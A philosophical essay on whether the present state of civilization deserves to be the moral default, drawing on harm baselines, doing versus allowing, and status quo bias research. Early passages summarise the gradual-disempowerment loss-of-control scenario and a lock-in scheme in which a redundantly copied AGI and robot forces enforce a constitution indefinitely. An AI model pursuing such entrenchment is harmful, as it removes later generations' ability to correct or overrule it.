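So far, something has always displaced the old arrangement, even if it was only a different culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the present arrangement could lapse without anyone attacking it. Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People control these systems deliberately to some extent, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also have to serve people because they cannot run without them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

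Firms need workers, so they have to pay them, and the workers spend their pay on what they want. Payments for labor have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and avoid enraging them. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. Ideas and customs survive only if people pass them on, so a custom that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

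AI that could do nearly all of this work would remove the need for people. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and states would face the same pressure from rival states. As wages fell, people would have less influence over what the economy produced. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and give them less say.

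One system might not be able to correct the failures of another. If the government supported everyone who lost their wages, people would depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue. At best, they might be rich but have little influence. At worst, they might be unable to afford food because AI companies could outbid them for land and energy. All of this could happen without a machine seizing power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, and as the result of many agents' actions with no single defining event.

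The comparison with oil states partly supports the argument, since it suggests that governments tend to become less responsive when they need their citizens less. But Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and remains one. This is only limited reassurance, because Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and nobody has ever observed a state that needed no people at all. The argument also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If AI stopped improving while it still needed human partners, firms and governments would still need people.

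This affects one reply to the persistence argument, which was that ordinary habits and institutions could hold the present in place without anyone intending it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the present has partly worked this way. People went to work and paid taxes for their own reasons, and as a side effect their institutions kept serving them. But that side effect depends on the institutions needing people, so it could disappear while everyone carried on as usual.

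### What could hold the present in place?

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks people may soon be able to control the distant future in a way they never could before. In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he responds to the view that the effects of anything we do now, short of causing extinction, will eventually fade. He accepts that civilization has always been in flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

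In his view, the flux has continued partly because rulers die. They also can't decide what the next generation will value, and they can't set up institutions that will reliably carry out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, could remove each of these limits. Suppose that one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution forever. MacAskill, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how it might do this:

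1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so, for example by building robot police and soldiers that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building others that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working versions learn and change, it restarts the original to check that they still have the same goals.

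The last step would be like asking the framers of the US Constitution what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Countries could enforce a treaty the same way, so lock-in wouldn't always need a single dominant power.

Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind to a computer and fills the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could instead design their successors. A dictator whose subjects were born loyal would not need to watch them. The usual causes of upheaval might also disappear, since a civilization that had already invented everything would face no disruptive inventions and a world government would have no foreign enemies. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely.

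Nobody would need all these powers at the start. MacAskill supposes that a world government can keep itself in power for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Doubling the period each time greatly reduces the number of stages needed to last a long time. To illustrate, suppose each stage has a 90% chance of success. The chance of completing n stages is then 0.9ⁿ, and they last 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years in total. The government has a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which take it past 10,000 years, and a 17% chance of completing 17, which take it past a million. If each stage lasted only 10 years, reaching 10,000 years would require 1,000 successes in a row, with a probability of about 2 in 10⁴⁶.

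MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it likely enough to matter. The first step is the weakest, since it requires people to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that current training methods can reliably do anything like that. The doubling isn't guaranteed either. The Soviet Union collapsed after about 70 years, even though a government that old has more experience than a new one.

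Even successful lock-in might not preserve the present. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. By that definition, an event that made radical change inevitable would also count. Whoever has the power to lock in a future will choose the one they want, which may not be the world of today. A tyrant might come closest to preserving the present. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, observes that a world dictatorship could safely stagnate because it would have no rivals to keep up with, and that "Avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow. But even a dictator who froze everything else would have to abolish today's independent states, elections that governments can lose, and children's freedom to grow up to disagree with their parents.

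The status quo has no aims of its own (premise 3 of the persistence argument), but people can act on its behalf. Americans have preserved their Constitution for more than 200 years without immortal rulers or obedient machines, though they have also amended it 27 times, once to abolish slavery. It is easier to imagine countries one day agreeing to have machines protect only a few features of the present, such as elections and existing borders, and leave the rest free to change. To guarantee those features for 10,000 years, the machines would have to be able to overrule every later generation that wanted to repeal the agreement, and no government today has that power over its successors.

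## If the status quo cannot keep itself going, does it lose its claim to be the default?

According to the persistence argument, the status quo is not the inaction default, because the present state of civilization would not last over long periods if nobody intervened. This is probably right as a forecast. With even a 1% chance of change per century, the present state has only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, and competition or cultural drift could end it without anyone intending to. Baum and colleagues also expect our descendants to eventually become a different species through genetic drift, the random change in how common each gene is from one generation to the next.

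The conclusion depends on the period, though. At the same rate, the present state has a 99% chance of lasting through the next century, and a city planning its sewers can reasonably assume that it will. The forecast also leaves open what would replace the present. The other 63% might be spread over dozens of very different futures, each with a chance of only a few percent. The status quo would then still be the most likely single future, even though it would be a poor forecast for 10,000 years from now.

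People who treat the status quo as the default often aren't forecasting at all. They use the present as a baseline, give it the benefit of the doubt, or let it win ties. A critic who wants to rule out these uses as well has to add a moral premise for each:

- For the baseline, that we should count gains and losses from what would happen if nobody acted.
- For the presumption, that only a state that would last unaided deserves the benefit of the doubt.
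- For the tie-breaker, that when two futures are equally good, the one that takes more effort to maintain should lose.

None of these follows from the fact that the present is fragile.

### No future is an agent

Premise 3 of the argument is that the status quo is not an agent and cannot maintain itself. But extinction and a world of redesigned minds are not agents either. If the inaction default had to be an agent, there would be no inaction default, yet something will happen if nobody intervenes.

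The forecast depends on whether a state tends to restore itself, which doesn't require it to have aims. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged, while one balanced on top of a dome rolls away. Suppose that civilization has a chance p each century of leaving its present state and, after leaving, a chance r each century of returning. Over a very long time, it will spend a share r/(p + r) of its centuries in the present state. If p is 1% and r is 9%, that share is 90%. If r is only 0.1%, the share is about 9%. Extinction is the extreme case, because r is then zero.

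The critic can accept all this, drop the word "agent", and restate the premise to say that nothing in the present state reliably restores it after a disturbance. This empirical claim is partly true. High prices bring in new supplies after a bad harvest, and voters can remove a failing government, but nothing similar would bring back today's families or nation states if they disappeared. Agents still matter in this version because they can restore the state they live in. Some futures might contain agents much better at this than we are, like the machines enforcing a constitution in MacAskill's Forethought essay.

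The repaired premise gives a better forecast, but it doesn't help answer the moral question. Extinction lasts without help better than any other state, and nobody thinks we should presume in its favor for that reason. So the ability to last without help isn't enough to give a future special standing. The critic could still claim that it is necessary, but would have to defend that claim separately for baselines, presumptions and ties.

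### Worse than before, or worse than otherwise?

Much of the philosophical work on baselines concerns harm. On many accounts, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they are in some comparison case, but philosophers disagree about which case to use. Immerman tests four candidates in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*.

The simplest baseline is how the person was doing before. Immerman's counterexample is a patient whose disease is making him feel worse and worse. His doctor gives him a treatment that slows the decline but doesn't stop it. He ends up worse off than before, so on this account the doctor harmed him, when in fact she helped. The comparison mixes the effects of the treatment with those of the disease. Medical researchers avoid this by comparing patients who got a treatment with patients who didn't, and Immerman concludes that a good baseline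 should also hold outside factors constant.

The most popular account of harm compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had not performed the action. This causes trouble in cases like that of a coach who chokes a philosopher in a rage. Without the control he learned in anger management, the coach would have dismembered him. The choking leaves the philosopher better off than dismemberment would have, so on this account it was not a harm. Immerman argues that the comparison case has to be neutral to avoid this problem.

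Immerman prefers to define the neutral case without moral content, as one in which the agent does nothing to the person. He prefers this to a moral definition, in which the agent does what duty requires and no more, because a parent may have a duty to throw a rock at a dog that is about to attack her toddler, and the rock still harms the dog. On his view, someone who neglects a pet has done something very wrong but hasn't harmed it, because neglect is a failure to help.

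The example of the declining patient supports the critic of the status quo. Suppose that today's values would fade over the next thousand years whatever anyone did, and that reformers replace them with others. Blaming the reformers for the whole difference between our values and the new ones would be like blaming a doctor for the patient's disease. The critic's premise about baselines is therefore a good one for judging what someone's action did.

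Whether anyone has lost anything is a separate question. Immerman's accounts are about harming, which is something an action or event does to a person. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, asks when a state of affairs constitutes a harm to someone, and she defends the "worse than before" answer against the usual counterexamples. Combining the two, we can say that the patient has suffered a real loss because he is worse off than before, even though his doctor didn't cause it. Similarly, the end of the present state could be a loss even if nobody is to blame for it, and measuring that loss from the present is not a mistake about causes.

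The philosopher Alastair Norcross would reject the search for a correct baseline. On his view, we can say only that an act leaves a person better or worse off than a particular alternative would have. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston defends the standard view that an act can harm someone without our naming an alternative. If Norcross is right that there is no correct baseline, no fact about what would last unaided could show that the present is the wrong one.

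All these accounts also need a person who is better or worse off, and over long periods there may be no such person. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, explain why, drawing on the philosophers Derek Parfit and Hilary Greaves. Which child a couple has depends on which of some 200 million sperm reaches the egg, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change that. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, a few of whom may conceive a child that day. Those children then affect other people's timing, and the differences spread. Two policies that lead to different civilizations a thousand years from now will therefore almost certainly lead to different people. Nobody in either civilization would be worse off than under the other policy, because under that policy they would never have existed. To compare such futures, we have to evaluate each civilization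 as a whole, without asking who gained and who lost.

### Two futures and three baselines

Suppose we score futures on continuity with the present and on welfare, and weight the two equally. The present scores 10 on continuity and 4 on welfare, or (10, 4). Future X keeps the present going and also scores (10, 4). Future Y gives up much of what we know for a large gain in welfare, and scores (4, 11). If nobody acts, civilization will drift to (4, 4), with as little continuity as Y and no more welfare than the present.

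We score a future by adding up its gains and losses from a baseline, counting losses either the same as gains or double. The table shows both methods for three baselines. The last baseline, (10, 11), combines the best continuity and the best welfare of any available future, though no single future has both.

| Baseline | X, losses count once | Y, losses count once | X, losses count double | Y, losses count double |
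|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present (10, 4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Where things would drift (4, 4) | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| An unreachable ideal (10, 11) | −7 | −6 | −14 | −12 |

When losses count once, Y wins by one point from every baseline. When losses count double, X wins if we start from the present, because Y's loss of 6 points of continuity counts as 12 and outweighs its gain of 7 points of welfare. Y still wins from the drift baseline, where neither future involves a loss, and from the ideal, where both involve only losses and doubling them all doesn't change the order.

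A baseline therefore changes the ranking only if we weigh losses differently from gains and the baseline makes some differences between the futures losses and others gains. Proving that the present is the wrong baseline gives someone who counts gains and losses equally no reason to rank the futures differently. In this example, a small extra weight on losses is enough to change the ranking. Measured from the present, Y scores 7 − 6w if each lost point counts w times as much as a gained point, so X wins when w is more than 7/6, or about 1.17.

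The example assumes that we know where things would drift. Suppose instead that the present has some chance q of lasting unaided, that civilization otherwise drifts to (4, 4), and that we average the scores from the two baselines, weighted by their probabilities. With losses counting double, X scores 6 − 6q and Y scores 7 − 12q, so X scores higher if q is more than one in six. If the chance of leaving the present state is 1% per century, q stays above one in six for about 18,000 years. Even someone who accepts the critic's baseline may therefore have to favor X for a long time, because the present might have lasted anyway. The exact figure depends on the invented scores, but the same result will hold whenever the present has a fair chance of surviving.

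People change their choices when only the baseline changes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for fighting a disease expected to kill 600. One plan would save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people, 72%, chose the certain plan. A second group was told about the same plans in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain plan. The first wording invites people to start from 600 deaths and count the survivors as gains, and the second to start from no deaths and count the dead as losses.

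Some philosophers think such results cast doubt on our moral intuitions about harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Frances Kamm's reply, which uses a case where everyone involved stands to lose. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom, because poisonous snakes will soon reach the town and kill anyone without it. She can get there in time only by running over a healthy person who is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to kill him, so a dislike of losses can't fully explain the intuition.

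### A standard nobody can reach

Defenders of the status quo could accept that it won't last and still use it as a baseline. Doctors measure a patient's recovery against full health even when he will never regain it. In the same way, we can use a standard to measure how far an option falls short, whether or not anyone can meet it.

The baseline can also affect how we choose between futures we can reach. Suppose X is no longer possible, the most anyone can save is a future Z that scores (9, 4), and losses count double. Measured from the present, Z scores −2 and Y still scores −5, so Z ranks higher. Measured from the drift baseline, Z scores 5 and Y scores 7, so Y ranks higher.

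The critic might reply that it makes no sense to fault a future for losing something nobody could have kept. This is true of the first point of continuity, which disappears whatever we choose. But that loss counts equally against both futures, so it cancels out. If we move the baseline to (9, 4), the best anyone can now do for continuity without raising welfare, Z scores 0 and Y scores −3. Z still wins by three points, so the fact that the present is unreachable makes no difference to the choice.

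The disagreement is over the other 5 points of continuity, which we could save but which would disappear if we did nothing. The critic sees saving them as a gain, while the defender sees giving them up as a loss. A forecast can't settle this, because the two sides agree about what will happen. They disagree about whether we owe more to things that exist now than to things we could bring about, and whether that's still true when keeping the existing things takes work.

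### What counts as doing nothing?

Many people think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If they are right, it matters whether a generation that lets the present state lapse has ended it or only failed to save it. To decide which, we have to know what would have counted as doing nothing.

The philosopher Alan Donagan suggested that we can tell whether someone did a harm or allowed it by asking what would have happened if he had been unable to act at the crucial moment, perhaps because he was asleep. If the harm would have happened anyway, he allowed it, and if not, he did it. By this test, a man who watches a stranger drown allows the death, while a man who holds the stranger's head under water kills him.

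The test gives a strange result when applied to all of humanity. Civilization would not last if everyone slept, so the status quo counts as something people actively produce every day, and even deciding to change nothing would count as doing something.

Restraint raises another difficulty. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an alarm will sound if Henry presses a button, and a muscle spasm is about to jerk his hand onto it. He suppresses the spasm with difficulty. By Donagan's test, Henry has kept the alarm silent, since it would have sounded if he had been asleep. Most people would say that he only refrained from setting it off. Now suppose rivalry gives every country a reason to let parents redesign their children, but all of them hold back. The human body as we know it can be the inaction default only if holding back counts as leaving humanity alone rather than intervening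 to preserve it, and the persistence argument does not settle which it is.

On Bennett's own account, someone brings about a death if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided it. Pouring salt on a slug is doing harm, because almost anything else would have spared the slug, while failing to move it out of the path of a car is allowing harm, because almost anything else would also have left it in the road. There are probably many more ways to change a civilization than to keep it as it is, so preserving the status quo would count as doing something, and letting it go would count as merely allowing it to end. But Bennett's account also suggests that the difference between doing and allowing has no moral weight in itself, since it is hard to see why the number of other options should matter morally.

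Even if doing nothing deserves special moral standing, that may not help the status quo. MacAskill and Mogensen use an enchanted pair of dice to show how much trouble this standing causes over long periods. Anyone who rolls the dice gets a dollar, but the roll saves a life if the total is below average and kills someone otherwise. Most people who think that harms weigh more than equal benefits would refuse to roll. Driving to the supermarket is much the same, because the trip changes who is born and so will eventually cause some fatal accidents and prevent others, while the driver gets only her groceries. If reasons against doing harm are stronger than both reasons to help and reasons against allowing harm, it seems that she should stay at home and do as little as possible for the rest of her life.

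MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and present it as a problem for the moral rules that lead to it. One reply is that the trip is permissible because, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, it makes nobody's prospects worse. They find this unconvincing and think the best response is to accept a demanding duty to improve the very long-term future. Either way, the argument is a problem for anyone who defends the status quo on the grounds that inaction is innocent, because the status quo depends on people acting.

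### Does needing upkeep weaken a claim?

A patient on a ventilator will die if the staff walk away, but nobody thinks this cancels her claim to their care. A garden needs weeding, and a constitution needs judges who will enforce it. In each case, the need for help can be a reason to give it. A critic who says that the status quo has no claim on us because it needs our help still has to explain why needing help would cancel that claim.

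The critic's best answer is that the status quo's need for upkeep weakens its claim to be the default but doesn't cancel it. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to aid. Kamm similarly argues that people have a stronger claim to what they would have without someone's current efforts than to what they have only because of those efforts. If the status quo exists only because we keep working at it, those who want us to continue are asking for aid, and refusing aid is usually easier to justify than interfering.

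How much easier depends on who provides the support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Jeff McMahan's test for cases where someone removes a protection. She allows harm only if she provided the protection herself and it either needs more from her to keep working or has not yet started to work. Otherwise, she does harm. In one of his cases, a firefighter puts a self-standing net at the foot of a burning building and leaves to help elsewhere. An enemy of a man falling from the building then takes the net away, which plainly counts as killing him.

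Civilization depends on both kinds of protection. Imagine a town below sea level with a dike that its ancestors built and pumps that a neighboring town runs at its own expense. If the neighbors switch off their pumps, they allow a flood, but if they knock down the dike, which was holding back the sea without their help, they cause one. Much of the status quo is like the dike because earlier generations built it, and like the pumps because it fails if living people stop working. By McMahan's test, a generation that dismantles an inherited institution may be doing harm because it has withdrawn more than its own aid, even though the institution could not have lasted without that aid.

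Even when something depends entirely on our efforts, it can be wrong to withdraw them. The neglected pet in Immerman's example has a claim to care because its owner took it on. Whether each generation takes on civilization in the same way, simply by being born into it, is a moral question, and people who value the same institutions could disagree about it. But needing our efforts doesn't by itself give something a claim to them, just as a police state's need for informers and censors doesn't give us a reason to supply them.

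Whether a state needs upkeep has even less to do with the burden of proof. A defendant in jail awaiting trial would stay locked up if every official went home, so jail is the inaction default. The law still presumes him innocent, because it is worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. The presumption depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and it would be just as strong if keeping it took a great deal of work. The critic's second premise, that only a state that would last unaided deserves the benefit of the doubt, is therefore false as a general rule. Someone who wants to presume in favor of the status quo still needs a reason, but doesn't have to show that the status quo would survive on its own.

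The premise about ties looks more reasonable, since between two equally good futures we might as well choose the one that takes less work. But change takes work too, so a fair comparison has to include the work of switching as well as the work of upkeep. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, mentions that the United States might be better off with the metric system and still do well to keep its present units, because switching would cost so much. If we leave out both kinds of work and two futures come out equal, they are not tied, and the one that takes less work overall is better. If we include both and the futures are still equal, we have already counted the upkeep and should not count it again to break the tie.

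## Is preferring the present state a bias?

Defenders of the status quo usually give reasons, but some may have preferred the present first and found the reasons afterwards. Economists and psychologists test for this kind of preference by offering several groups the same options and changing only which one is current.

### The experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students. In one question, students chose from a list of investments for a large inheritance from a great-uncle. In one version the inheritance came as cash. In others, much of it was already in one of the listed investments, and students were told that the taxes and fees for moving it were insignificant. When the inheritance came as cash, 32% of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% when it was already in municipal bonds and 21% when it was in something else.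 Some of these groups were small (the 47% is 9 of 19 students), but 46 of the 66 comparisons in the main part of the study came out in the same order.

Two equations summarize the results. If a share N of people choose an option when none is marked as current, then

- the share choosing it when it is current is 0.17 + 0.83N, and
- the share choosing it when another option is current is 0.83N.

According to Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations, making one of two equally popular options the current one gives it a lead of about 59% to 41%. The relative advantage is larger when there are more options. If the equations held for ten equally attractive futures, about 25% of people would choose the current one and about 8% would choose each of the others. This is an extrapolation, since the equations were fitted to choices among two to four options, such as jobs, investments or car colors. Samuelson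 and Zeckhauser also found that the bias was weaker when people had a strong preference.

Some of the effect could be sensible, because a predecessor's decision is some evidence of what works. In another question, students had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. They gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average if the previous water commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the previous commissioner had given it 300,000. The students' answers about moving offices are harder to explain, since the new landlord would pay the moving costs. Students who imagined working in an old building would accept a rent increase worth about 10% of the newer building's rent to move there, while those who imagined working in the newer building wanted a 22% reduction to move to the old one.

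The students had no money at stake, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the same tendency in real decisions. They compared Harvard employees who were choosing a health plan for the first time with employees who already had one. According to the reference entry *Status quo bias*, one plan with much better premiums and deductibles had a growing share among new employees but a much smaller share among older enrollees. Some older enrollees may have stayed with their plans to keep their doctors, but that can't explain the same tendency in retirement savings. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, report that teachers in the 1988 data tended to keep the same division between funds, although changing it was easy and cost almost nothing.

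Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe an experiment in which some students received a mug and others a bar of chocolate. Anyone could swap by holding up a card, but only about 10% did. If receiving a gift had no effect on how much students liked it, about half should have swapped, whichever gift was more popular. For example, if 80% of students preferred mugs, then 20% of those with mugs and 80% of those with chocolate would have swapped, which is half of everyone if the groups were the same size.

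Bostrom and Ord don't treat this as clear evidence of bias, because the students may have grown fond of their gifts, and fondness is not a mistake. They think fondness is less likely to explain the results of a survey of electricity customers in California. Some customers had a much more reliable supply than others, and each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper service. In the other group, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. Households may have arranged their lives around the supply they were used to, though, so even these answers may not all be mistakes.

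Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the 1988 questions in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants. They found the bias again in the questions about a budget, an inheritance and a job, but not in the one about the color of a car. The car question had also given mixed results in 1988. When the only colors were tan and white, 40% of students chose tan if it was the current color and 52% if white was, the reverse of the usual pattern. When there were four colors, the bias toward the current color was strong.

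The tendency therefore seems real, at least where people don't feel strongly. But these researchers could only compare groups. They could show that some people would have chosen differently if another option had been the status quo, but not whether a particular person is mistaken to want to keep the world as it is.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a four-step test for whether a particular judgment reflects status quo bias. Their main example is a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. Many people think its long-run consequences would be bad overall, perhaps because smarter people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons.

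1. Someone judges that raising a quantity, such as average intelligence, would make things worse overall.
2. We ask them whether lowering the same quantity would make things better.
3. If they think that lowering it would also make things worse, they are committed to the view that the present level is a *local optimum*, meaning that it is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. They then have to explain why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

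The argument for calling it a bias is that a quantity can take many values and only a few of them are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering the quantity should therefore explain why its present value is better. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents designing their children, but he doesn't need such an explanation, because he seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children and so would welcome a change in the other direction. The US President's Council on Bioethics, however, expressed doubts about extending human life and also said it would not favor shortening it, without explaining why the present length should be better than both.

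Bostrom and Ord allow four kinds of reason for preferring the present state, though they think none of them justifies keeping human intelligence at its current level. The first is that evolution has already found the best level. If human hearts had been too large or too small for our bodies, natural selection would probably have corrected them. But our ancestors' brains had to run on scarce food and fit through the birth canal, while many people today have plenty to eat and can give birth by caesarean section. Evolution also favors traits that help us leave descendants, whether or not they help us live well.

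Another explanation is that the change would cost too much. If everyone became four inches taller, they would need different clothes, vehicles and buildings and would gain very little. Bostrom and Ord reply that the transition cost occurs only once, while the benefits of greater intelligence would be permanent. This reply is stronger over longer periods. A change that costs 500 units and brings in 1 unit a year breaks even after 500 years. Few governments would accept such a long wait, but it is short when comparing million-year futures.

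Someone might also appeal to risk if the possible losses are greater than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty alone favors neither side, because the results could also be better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or modern technology. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) accepts that the enhanced creatures would probably live longer, but he sees no good reason to think they would be happier.

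The remaining explanation appeals to effects on particular people. Some philosophers hold that we should benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we do, and that we have no general reason to create people with better lives. On this view, we may have little reason to make a change that replaces us with a different, better-off population. Bostrom and Ord reply that existing people could also benefit, since smarter children might find cures for their diseases and support them better in old age. They concede that a radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original one. But children change profoundly as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them.

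Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord's list omits a way to meet the burden of proof, and that they need to define the burden more clearly. The burden can't be to show that change would be bad, because someone who fails the test might still be right. A person can oppose a policy purely out of habit, unaware of excellent reasons against it. Failing the test is evidence about why she holds her opinion. It means her opinion no longer counts as a reason against the change, but it doesn't give a reason to make the change.

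The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to shifting the burden of proof at all. He compares Bostrom and Ord to creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution from biologists. Clarke thinks the comparison fails, because creationists ignore overwhelming evidence for evolution, while opponents of enhancement have no comparable evidence for their view.

### When the status quo moves by itself

The simple test works most naturally for a quantity that stays where it is unless someone changes it, while Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* is for one that moves by itself. They imagine that a poison nobody can remove has entered the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in everyone who drinks the water. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise intelligence just enough to cancel the damage, and Bostrom and Ord assume that people should take it.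 Many years later, the poison begins to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, people will become more intelligent than they were before the poison arrived. Bostrom and Ord then ask whether people should pour more poison into the water to keep their intelligence where it is.

Bostrom and Ord test for status quo bias with a thought experiment. A poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a gene therapy that permanently raises it by enough to cancel the effect. Later the poison begins to clear, and their intelligence will rise above its original level unless they add more poison to the water. Bostrom and Ord think adding it would be absurd. If people leave the water alone, they will end up as intelligent as if they had taken the therapy without any poison in the water. Anyone who would accept the therapy and later refuse to add the poison therefore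 has a strong reason to think that enhancement would be good even now, with the water clean.

The story separates two meanings of "the status quo", the current level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes (the inaction default). Keeping intelligence at its current level would take action twice, once to prevent a fall and once to prevent a rise. Someone's answers about whether to act in each case together suggest what they care about.

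| Act to stop the fall? | Act to stop the rise? | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The current level is worth keeping |
| No | No | It is better not to intervene |
| Yes | No | A higher level would be better |
| No | Yes | A lower level would be better |

Bostrom and Ord think it could be reasonable both to start an intervention that preserves people's height and to stop it later. If something were about to make people shorter, they might have reason to take growth hormone so that they still fit their clothes and buildings. If that cause then went away, they might have reason to stop taking the hormone.

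Clarke, writing ten years after the double test appeared, knew of no philosopher who had applied it in print, though two writers on the ethics of nanotechnology, Nordmann and Christian Weidemann, had criticized it. One weakness is its treatment of transition costs. Bostrom and Ord say that the test already includes these, since anyone who refuses the poison has taken all the costs of becoming more intelligent into account. But keeping intelligence at its present level has a cost only when it requires poisoning the water. Suppose, for illustration, that higher intelligence is worth 5 units, that adjusting to it costs 8, and that poisoning the water costs 4. Refusing the poison leaves people at 5 − 8 = −3, which is better than the −4 they would get by using it. In a world where the water was always clean, taking the therapy also leaves them at −3, but doing nothing leaves them at 0. They would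 therefore be right to refuse both the poison and the therapy.

The test is more reliable when holding a quantity in place is easy at both stages. Suppose concern for strangers starts to fade as part of the cultural drift that Hanson describes, and schools keep it steady by teaching more of it. A century later, the cause of the decline goes away, and concern for strangers starts to rise above its old level. The schools could easily stop the rise by dropping the extra lessons. If we would want them to keep the extra lessons, we think more concern for strangers than people have today would be better, and we have a reason to aim for it now.

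Over thousands of years, most features of civilization will probably change without anyone intending it. Someone who opposes both deliberate changes to human values and any effort to stop those values from drifting can't say she is protecting today's values. She must think either that interfering is wrong or that the drift will turn out well.

### A reason that depends on what exists

Both tests treat the present level as just one level among others. Nebel argues that its being the present one can matter. He uses "status quo bias" for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, without assuming that the tendency is irrational, and he argues that it can be fully rational if value conservatism is true. (The main defence of that view comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen.)

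A simple formula shows how this would meet the reversal test. Let V(x) be how good level x is, leaving aside what exists now. If we are at level a, and any change destroys existing things whose loss counts for c, then moving to x is worthwhile only if

V(x) − V(a) > c.

Suppose that any move away from the present level, a, causes a loss of c. A change in either direction is then not an improvement if it gains c or less before counting that loss. The present level is therefore a local optimum, and this is no coincidence, because the same loss would come from leaving whatever level we happened to be at.

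After a change, the same formula favors the new level, so someone could reasonably oppose moving from A to B and later oppose moving back. Nebel thinks it can be rational for our preferences to depend on where we start, even though this looks inconsistent. In the Book of Job, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and eventually gives him ten more. Job had reason to want his first family to survive, however good the second turned out to be.

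Nebel's view casts doubt on one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's illustrations of the bias. The West German government had to move a small town to make way for a mine, and planners offered the residents scores of possible layouts. The residents chose one much like their old town, whose winding streets had grown up over centuries without a plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser think the old layout was probably inefficient. But if the residents valued their streets as part of a shared way of life, they may have had a good reason to copy them, even though the original streets were going to be destroyed.

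The defence covers only things that are valuable in themselves. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without expense or disruption, reversing every road sign and retraining every driver overnight. Most people would see no reason to keep driving on the left just because Britain does so now. Conservatism also gives no reason to preserve injustice. Nebel warns that people may give the principle too much weight and use it to rationalize a preference they would have had anyway.

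To guard against this, anyone who relies on the formula should state how large c is before seeing the alternatives. Someone who thinks that our existing ways of life are worth a sacrifice of 5 units should accept a change that gains 10. If she raises c whenever a better alternative appears, the reversal test can never reveal a bias, and we again have reason to suspect one.

### Can we reverse a whole future?

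Bostrom and Ord's test applies to a quantity that can go up or down by degrees. But the million-year futures that philosophers compare differ in population, lifespan, government, family life and much else at once. A civilization that spreads through the galaxy differs from ours in all these ways and has no obvious opposite to consider.

Testing each feature of a civilization separately can miss improvements, because the features depend on each other. Suppose that longer lives alone would make the world too crowded, and that fewer births alone would make its population shrink too fast. Someone might then be right that changing either quantity alone, in either direction, would be worse than the present, with a score of −1. But living longer and having fewer children might together keep the population steady and score +2, so the present would pass every separate test and still be worse than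 the combined change.

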